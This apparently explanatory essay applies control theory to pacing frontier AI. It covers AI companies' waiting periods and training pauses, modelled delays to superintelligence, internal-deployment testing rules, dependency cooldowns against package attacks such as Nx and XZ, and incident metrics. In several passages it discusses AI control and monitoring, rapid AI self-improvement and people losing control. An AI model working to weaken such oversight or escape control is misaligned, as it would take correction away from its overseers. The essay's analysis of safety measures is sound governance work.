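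The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure, and adds that Anthropic may lengthen its wait. The model of growth shows how strong that pressure could be. If two companies start level and only one adopts a wait, then after a year the other company's newest model would be about 1.7 times as capable as the waiting company's with a 14-day wait, and about 7 times as capable with a 90-day wait. A law that applied to both would remove this disadvantage, at least between companies in the same country.

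Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons. This slightly overstates what a wait can do, because enough control rods can shut a reactor down, while a wait can only slow the growth. Delayed neutrons are a closer match. Fewer than 1 per cent of the neutrons in a uranium reactor emerge between a fraction of a second and about a minute after an atom splits, but they slow the chain reaction enough for the control system to keep up.

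Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if safety and security haven't improved enough. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though the count doesn't measure how serious they were.

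OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores for its attempts at tasks. Staff used the pause to strengthen the computer systems in which the models train, test them against attacks, and extend monitoring to more of them. When OpenAI published its account on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller runs.

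Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had halted any of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Its policy had committed it to pausing once a model reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and it thought Astra might have reached that level. Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders wrote in November that they had also taken a step similar to Anthropic's pretraining delay with their next flagship model.

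Unlike a one-off pause, a repeated wait adds to the delay with every doubling. If a company stopped all progress for two weeks, it would reach every later milestone two weeks late. In the invented example, a 14-day wait adds nine days to every doubling, so the total delay exceeds two weeks from the second doubling onwards. OpenAI's pause stopped only some of its research, but it improved the correction loop directly by giving staff time to extend monitoring.

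The restrictions seem to have delayed some safety work too. Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in any research cluster job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked the jobs one by one and moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. Giving that work priority keeps the correction loop's delay as short as possible while still delaying the growth loop.

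### How much time would the waits buy?

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of these waits with its model of how AI could automate AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports delays to two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

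| Wait | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. He assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. For the 14-day figures, he assumes that the wait stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research. The delays would be shorter if a company applied the wait only to major new models or dropped it when a competitor got ahead.

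The two sets of estimates look consistent, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent. If the model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, all the figures will be wrong in the same direction.

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are modest because researchers keep using their current best model, which is only slightly behind the new one. A longer wait also causes less delay per day of waiting. The 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as the 14-day one but delays superintelligence only 3.4 times as much. In the Lambert example, it adds 3.7 times as much to the doubling time.

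Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI companies to stop, reaches a higher figure in a rough calculation. He assumes that Claude will go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where people lose control. If all progress stopped during each wait, 14 days per generation would add up to 84 days. Häggström considers these assumptions optimistic, and 84 days is still far less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might gain.

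The six-week pretraining delay does much less in Lifland's model, pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Both could be right, since Anthropic may give up a real commercial advantage without delaying dangerous AI by much.

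Neither estimate includes what Anthropic's staff did with the time. If the 18,000 fixes make it harder to steal a model, the delay could be worthwhile even if it slowed the growth loop by only three days.

A government could slow growth more by reducing the gain, g. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power used to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of very fast AI self-improvement, by a year. In the invented example, halving g doubles the doubling time to 120 days, the same effect as a 120-day wait.

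Another option is a freeze, which bars every model above a chosen capability from AI research. While the freeze lasts, the researchers' rate of progress in the equation stays constant, so capability grows linearly instead of exponentially. If the freeze began at today's level, capability would take about 87 days to double the first time, 173 days the second and 346 the third.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate caps on computing power about as highly as waits and freezes, or slightly higher. Political feasibility aside, they would combine them, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait or freeze has more effect in the long term.

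### When the repair has to wait too

Some waiting periods delay corrections as well as growth. In the LessWrong forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a fixed testing period before a company can use a new model internally. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

Under this proposal, the developer regularly saves versions of a model during training and sends an auditor a "hash" of each, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. For the next X days, staff may use that version only for safety testing. Training can continue during the wait. Annawang decided against blocking it, partly because that would give developers a reason to save fewer versions for testing. The rule applies to families of models that are substantially more capable than the last family to complete its wait.

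The proposal has an emergency exception. If a harmful model is already causing damage and its developer has just trained a patched version that could counter it, the auditor can let the developer use that one version early, but only to respond to that incident. A public body then confirms or revokes the decision.

The exception is needed because the patched model is both a new model and a correction. Without the exception, the wait would slow the growth loop but also add at least ten days to the correction loop's delay. A correction for the harm that doubles every day has to take effect within 35 hours, so the patch would come far too late.

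An exception for emergencies doesn't cover ordinary faults, which a team could still overcorrect. Suppose a team reduces a fault by retraining its model, with a gain of 0.1 per day and a delay of 10 days (invented numbers). The critical delay is 15.7 days, so a ten-day wait before each retrained version would raise the delay to 20 days and make the loop unstable, unless the team lowered its gain below 0.079 per day. The team could avoid the wait by correcting the fault with a filter or by returning to an older model that has already been tested.

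Anthropic's wait mostly avoids this problem because it restricts only capabilities research. Staff can use a new model immediately for security work or to monitor other models. But the narrower rule offers less protection if the new model is dangerous to use inside the company. It also requires someone to decide which research counts as improving capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this difficult, since most research probably mixes safety and capabilities work.

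Delaying only the public release can make AI development less safe. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a company can keep using the unreleased model to build the next one, so the growth loop continues at full speed. Meanwhile, outside researchers and governments learn about the model's abilities later, which lengthens the delay in society's correction loop.

According to the article, holding a model back can reduce misuse in the short term. That may be enough to justify Anthropic's recent pause on releasing new frontier models to the public. But if the public has to wait much longer than 14 days, Anthropic's researchers will be using models that outsiders can't examine. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, the public would probably get each model before the company could use it for AI research.

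### Waiting a week before installing new code

Software developers use a similar wait to protect against malicious updates. Most programs depend on packages, which are code that other people publish. Automated tools download and update these packages, so if an attacker takes over a popular one and publishes a harmful version, the tools can install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. A "dependency cooldown" makes the tools ignore any version less than, say, seven days old.

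In November 2025, the security engineer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns by examining ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that in each one, the attacker prepared and then had a window of opportunity until someone detected the attack, disabled the package and began to repair the damage. According to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026), the window was shorter than a week in eight of the ten cases, so a seven-day cooldown would have blocked those eight attacks.

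In the August 2025 attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software, the harmful versions were available for only four or five hours. *Dependency cooldowns* reports that the attacker published them at 22:32 UTC, someone alerted the package registry at 02:44, and the registry removed them within an hour. In that time, the attacker stole passwords and other secrets from thousands of developers. A one-day cooldown before installing new versions would have protected them.

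A cooldown helps only if it is longer than the time people usually take to detect an attack. The XZ backdoor, one of the ten attacks, went undetected for about five weeks in 2024, until an engineer investigated why his logins had become slightly slower. A seven-day cooldown wouldn't have stopped it. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* points out that waiting also doesn't protect users from accidental flaws, since these can go unnoticed for much longer than any cooldown.

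Someone also has to look for the attack during the wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* agrees that people find most attacks within a few days, but objects that those who wait rely on others to install the package first. If everybody waited a week, some attacks might go unnoticed for a week longer. Security companies can scan new packages without installing them in real projects, which partly answers the objection, but Datadog notes that scanners catch only attacks that match their rules.

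A more serious objection is that cooldowns also delay security fixes. Because a fix is itself a new version, a seven-day cooldown leaves users exposed to a known flaw for an extra week, and publishing the fix may have shown attackers where the flaw is. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) goes further, accepting that cooldowns are easy to use but rejecting Woodruff's description of them as "incredibly effective".

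In a Hacker News thread on *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, the commenter layer8 replied that the extra delay rarely matters, because much software already updates only every few weeks or months and attackers can exploit most accidental flaws only in special circumstances. Layer8 advises following reports of new flaws and dealing with the critical ones individually. This argument gets weaker as attackers get faster at turning a published fix into an attack.

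Since September 2025, the package managers pnpm and Yarn have let users set a minimum age for new versions and exempt packages they trust. These exemptions serve the same purpose as annawang's emergency exception and have a similar weakness, because an attacker could present a harmful update as an urgent fix. Approving one named version for one incident is safer than exempting everything from a trusted publisher, because an attacker might take over the publisher's account.

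For AI models, 14 days may be too short to find serious faults. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR spent three weeks actively evaluating GPT-5, and testers of GPT-4 found some worrying capabilities only after two months.

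Suppose testers take 20 days on average to find a fault and are equally likely to find it on any day. They would find half of such faults in a 14-day wait, three quarters in 28 days and 99 per cent in 90 days. These figures assume that people test the model throughout the wait. During Anthropic's 14 days, staff can also find faults while using the model for other work, whereas under annawang's rule only safety testers could find them.

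## Can an organisation measure its own margin?

An AI developer could estimate the delay margin of a narrow loop, such as adjusting a safety filter, but probably not yet of its whole process for finding and fixing faults. It can log most of the delay, but the strength of its corrections and the growth of uncorrected faults are much harder to measure.

The margin is also very sensitive to errors in these estimates, because it is the difference between two larger numbers. In the invented loop with a gain of 0.1 per hour and a delay of 10 hours, the margin is 5.7 hours. If the company knew the gain only to within 20 per cent and the delay to within 10 per cent, the margin could be from 2.1 to 10.6 hours.

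### What a developer would need to log

| Quantity | What to log | How hard it is today |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | When each fault began, and when staff flagged it, judged it and released a fix | Easy except for the start, which engineers have to work out afterwards |
| Gain | Each observed error and the size of the correction it led to | Easy for a filter setting, hard for retraining |
| Growth rate | How often the fault occurred before anyone corrected it | Possible only if old records survive and staff may search them |
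| Time before a fix shows its effect | The error rate with and without the fix | Easy if the developer releases fixes in stages |

Anthropic's account of the three Claude bugs gives the dates when each fault began and ended, so at least one developer can reconstruct the delay for a major incident. Morgan (2026) proposes that companies record the model version, data sources, policies, monitoring signals and escalation outcomes behind each decision. Morgan wants these records for accountability and calls a system stable when a company can trace its decisions this way, whereas in control theory a system is stable when disturbances die out. With time stamps, the same records would also help engineers date a fault.

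An organisation can estimate the gain from a staged release, for example by applying a fix to half the servers. The difference in error between the two halves shows how much of the fault the fix removes and how long it takes to work. Comparing the error before and after a correction tends to overstate the gain, because teams usually act when the error is unusually high and part of the fall would have happened anyway.

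The growth rate is the hardest to estimate, because a responsible developer won't let a harmful fault run to see how fast it grows. It has to rely on data from before anyone noticed the fault, and even then other changes can look like growth. The share of requests that the routing bug affected rose twentyfold in 26 days, equivalent to doubling every six days, but most of the rise followed Anthropic's traffic change.

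### Why the average delay misleads

Users experience longer delays than a company's average suggests. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains that someone who arrives at a random moment during an outage is more likely to have landed in a long one. If X is the length of an outage and E means the average, that person's average wait is

E[X²] / (2·E[X]).

In Brooker's example, half of all outages last no more than 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts 10 hours or more. The average outage lasts just over an hour, but the average user who runs into an outage hits one that lasts about six hours. Brooker gives six hours as the recovery time users experience, but his formula gives about three, because users arrive on average halfway through the outage.

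Suppose a loop makes many small corrections at once, each with its own delay. In the one-variable model, this loop is stable whenever the average delay is below π/(2k), however long the longest delays are. The late corrections arrive at different points in the cycle and partly cancel. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones, the loop is stable at any gain.

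The average is therefore a cautious guide when long and short delays are mixed together, but it can hide an unstable period when the long delays are clustered. The team that halved its delay and then doubled its gain had a critical delay of 7.85 hours. Suppose its corrections take 5 hours for 51 weeks of the year and 10 hours in one week when several reviewers are ill. The average for the year is 5.1 hours, which looks safe, but in that one week the swings grow about eighteenfold. To spot this, the company has to record the date of each delay as well as its length.

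### Can a company tell that its repairs got faster?

Many software companies track their mean time to repair, but a modest improvement in it is very hard to detect. The best-known evidence is *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report by Davidovič. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running.) The report used incident records from three companies, which had 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents according to slides published by USENIX, a computing association.

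Davidovič ran a simulation in which the right answer was known. He compared two random samples of incidents after shortening every incident in one of them by 10 per cent, as if the company had bought a product that worked. He repeated this many times and found that he could not reliably detect the improvement by comparing the averages. The average could also appear to improve or get worse when nothing had changed.

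The cause is that most incidents are short, so one or two very long ones can determine the average. In a public database of incident reports, 53 per cent of incidents ended within two hours, according to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, but a few lasted far longer. *MTTR* (2024) illustrates the problem with invented data for a company that has 25 incidents a month and a true average of 15 minutes. The monthly average started below 5 minutes, rose to about 12, fell steadily for several months and then jumped. A manager would probably have looked for reasons for these changes, although all the incidents came from the same distribution.

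Nash, who runs the public database, repeated Davidovič's simulation with its data in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to the right answer, and even its results were sometimes wrong. Nash adds that the durations are unreliable, because someone has to decide when an incident started and stopped. She concludes that companies should drop the average and study individual incidents in depth.

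In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff (2025) argues that it would be a mistake to stop using durations altogether. He ran a new simulation with a better statistical test, which compares the logarithms of durations so that very long incidents count for less.

| Real reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | How often the test detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
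| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 38% |
| 50% | 100 | 97% |

Chance alone would produce a "success" about 2.5 per cent of the time, so a 10 per cent reduction in incident duration is almost impossible to detect with 100 incidents in each group. Benninghoff treats 100 incidents as roughly a year's worth for one company. At that rate, the company would need about 80 years of data to confirm a 10 per cent reduction, but could detect a halving within two years.

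This makes review latency much easier to study than the whole delay. A developer may have only a few major incidents a year, but its reviewers handle many cases a day. In the earlier queueing example, extra reviewers cut the average latency from two days to a third of a day. If latencies varied as much as Benninghoff's incidents, about 15 cases before the change and 15 after it would usually be enough to detect the difference. The team would want several weeks of data, though, because cases in the same queue tend to be slow at the same time. Even then, it couldn't assume that the whole correction loop had sped up by as much.

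### Looking for swings

A company can also look for signs of instability without estimating the gain or the growth rate. In the one-variable model, a five-day delay at the edge of stability would produce swings that repeat about every 20 days, four times the delay. Further inside the stable range, each cycle takes longer, and the swings die out sooner.

| k·τ | Length of a full swing with a five-day delay | What is left of a swing one cycle later |
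|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 days | 0.2% |
| 1 | 23.5 days | 22% |
| 1.3 | 21 days | 57% |
| 1.57 (the edge) | 20 days | 100% |

The length of each swing hardly changes near the edge of stability, so the company learns more from how quickly the swings fade. The length is mainly useful for ruling out causes. The main swing in this model always lasts more than twice the delay, so a weekly rise and fall in complaints can't come from a loop with a five-day delay. A monthly one could, but it could also come from customers' billing cycles. If the company cut its delay to three days and kept the gain the same, swings caused by the loop would fade much faster, while those caused by billing would continue.

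This test is slow because a year contains only 18 swings of 20 days, and new faults keep disturbing the pattern. Reviewers may also change how strongly they correct faults during that year.

### Does slow recovery mean the edge is near?

A system close to the edge of stability often takes longer to recover from small disturbances. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues proposed using this "critical slowing down" to warn of sudden changes in systems such as lakes, climates and financial markets. Experiments with lasers and neurons had already confirmed the effect. Most of the paper is about systems that tip from one state into another, but Scheffer and colleagues note that the slowing also occurs before a stable system starts to oscillate, and too much delay causes this kind of oscillation. Near that edge, a small disturbance sets off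 a long series of swings before the system settles.

A developer could test this deliberately, for example by making a filter slightly too strict without telling the review team and timing how long the team takes to restore the original setting. Scheffer and colleagues point out that such a disturbance can be small enough to pose no risk of pushing the system past a tipping point.

The result would be easy to misread, because weak corrections also make recovery slow. In a loop with a gain of 0.1 per hour and a delay of one hour, halving the gain makes errors fade about half as fast but doubles the critical delay from 15.7 hours to 31.4. The company should therefore check whether the error overshoots. Repeated overshoots during a slow recovery suggest that the loop is close to instability. If there are none, the corrections are usually just weak, which is dangerous mainly for faults that grow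 by themselves.

Scheffer and colleagues describe two more signs, for systems that nobody can disturb on purpose. The system's fluctuations get larger, and each reading becomes more like the one before. For a loop with 20-day swings, the second sign would appear in daily readings. But readings five days apart would be almost unrelated, and those ten days apart would be nearly opposite relative to the average, so a company that compared only weekly reports could miss this sign.

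Ecologists have tried these signals on real data for years, with mixed results. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a sudden transition. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain that sudden transitions can also happen without the signals. A large shock can cause a transition with no slowing down beforehand, and in some models recovery gets faster as the transition approaches. Many ecological records are also too short or too coarse for the method, and a developer that replaces its model every few months would have the same difficulty.

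### Drills with a delayed response

A drill could measure the critical delay more directly. Staff would handle a simulated incident in which each correction takes effect only after a set delay, and the organisers would repeat it with longer delays until the team's corrections no longer settled the error. If the team copes with a four-hour delay but its corrections start to oscillate at eight hours, the critical delay is between four and eight hours. If its real corrections take three hours, its margin is between one and five hours.

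Holding back the response to a real incident would harm users, so the drill needs a convincing simulation. *a world model for operations* (2026) describes one for online services, which models a company's servers, queues and failures and feeds realistic readings to a fake set of monitoring tools. A fault injector can then cut a network connection, release a bad setting or start a slow memory leak that sets off an alarm four hours later. The simplest versions need so little computing power that they can be run millions of times, but they can't produce a kind of failure that their designers left out.

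Unlike logs, a drill can show whether people correct more cautiously when they know the response will be late. But its designers decide how fast the simulated fault grows and how well each fix works, so the result depends partly on their assumptions. A drill also takes time, because three full swings with an eight-hour delay last about four days, though the organisers could skip the quiet hours. Teams that repeat the drill will also get better at it, as players of the beer game did.

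### Control theory in AI governance

Two recent papers apply control theory to AI governance, but neither contains the measurements needed to calculate a delay margin. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) treats governance as a supervisory loop around an AI system and the people who use it. The loop tracks four quantities: how far the system's fairness has drifted, how much real choice people keep, how much mental effort the system requires of them, and how clear its explanations are. When any of these crosses its limit, the organisation steps in, for instance by adding human review or restoring an earlier version of the system.

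In symbols, the system's next state depends on its current state x, the intervention u and outside disturbances w, and the organisation sees only an imperfect observation y:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)) and y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t).

Basir says that this is an illustration and does not guarantee that the system will be stable or stay within its limits. The case studies are also illustrative, with no data from a working system. Some quantities would need more precise definitions before anyone could measure them. Basir defines the score for human choice as one minus the share of forced or irreversible actions in one place and as one minus the share of fully automated decisions in another, so a limit of 0.8 would mean different things under the two definitions.

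The main difficulty with delay is that Basir includes "reporting latency" in v, along with measurement noise. Averaging can reduce the noise but not the latency. The framework recommends the smallest intervention that would bring the system back within its limits. An organisation that applies that rule every day to data four days old will overcorrect, as the daily review team did. Replacing h(x(t)) with h(x(t − d)), where d is the age of the data, would make this problem visible in the equations. Basir counts time in audit periods, so an organisation would also have to convert d into days.

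Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues more broadly that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Perrier thinks too much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise. The paper sorts possible controls into ten layers, from computer hardware to society, so that researchers can see how a control in one layer affects the others.

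In its worked example, training adjusts a model's weights, with some random noise, and a single score, such as one for toxicity, measures the model's behaviour. A standard method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, then estimates the weights from the score and chooses the adjustment with the lowest expected penalty. Textbooks already prove that this method is optimal for linear systems with known equations, so the example proves nothing new about AI models. Each adjustment also takes effect at the very next step, so the example can't show what longer delays would do. John Doyle showed in 1978 that controllers of this kind, though optimal, have no guaranteed stability margins.

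The example also needs more information than one score can provide. Suppose the score is the sum of two weights. If one rises by 5 and the other falls by 5, the score stays the same. When noise affects both weights separately, the error in the estimates grows without limit, and the steady estimator that Perrier describes doesn't exist. A company that tracked its AI system with a single safety score would likewise miss changes that cancel out in the score.

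Perrier answers the objection that AI models are too complex for control theory by pointing out that even approximate models can give useful safety limits. That is reasonable, and π/(2k) is one such limit. But a company needs a value for k to use it, and Perrier leaves realistic models of how AI agents behave to future research.
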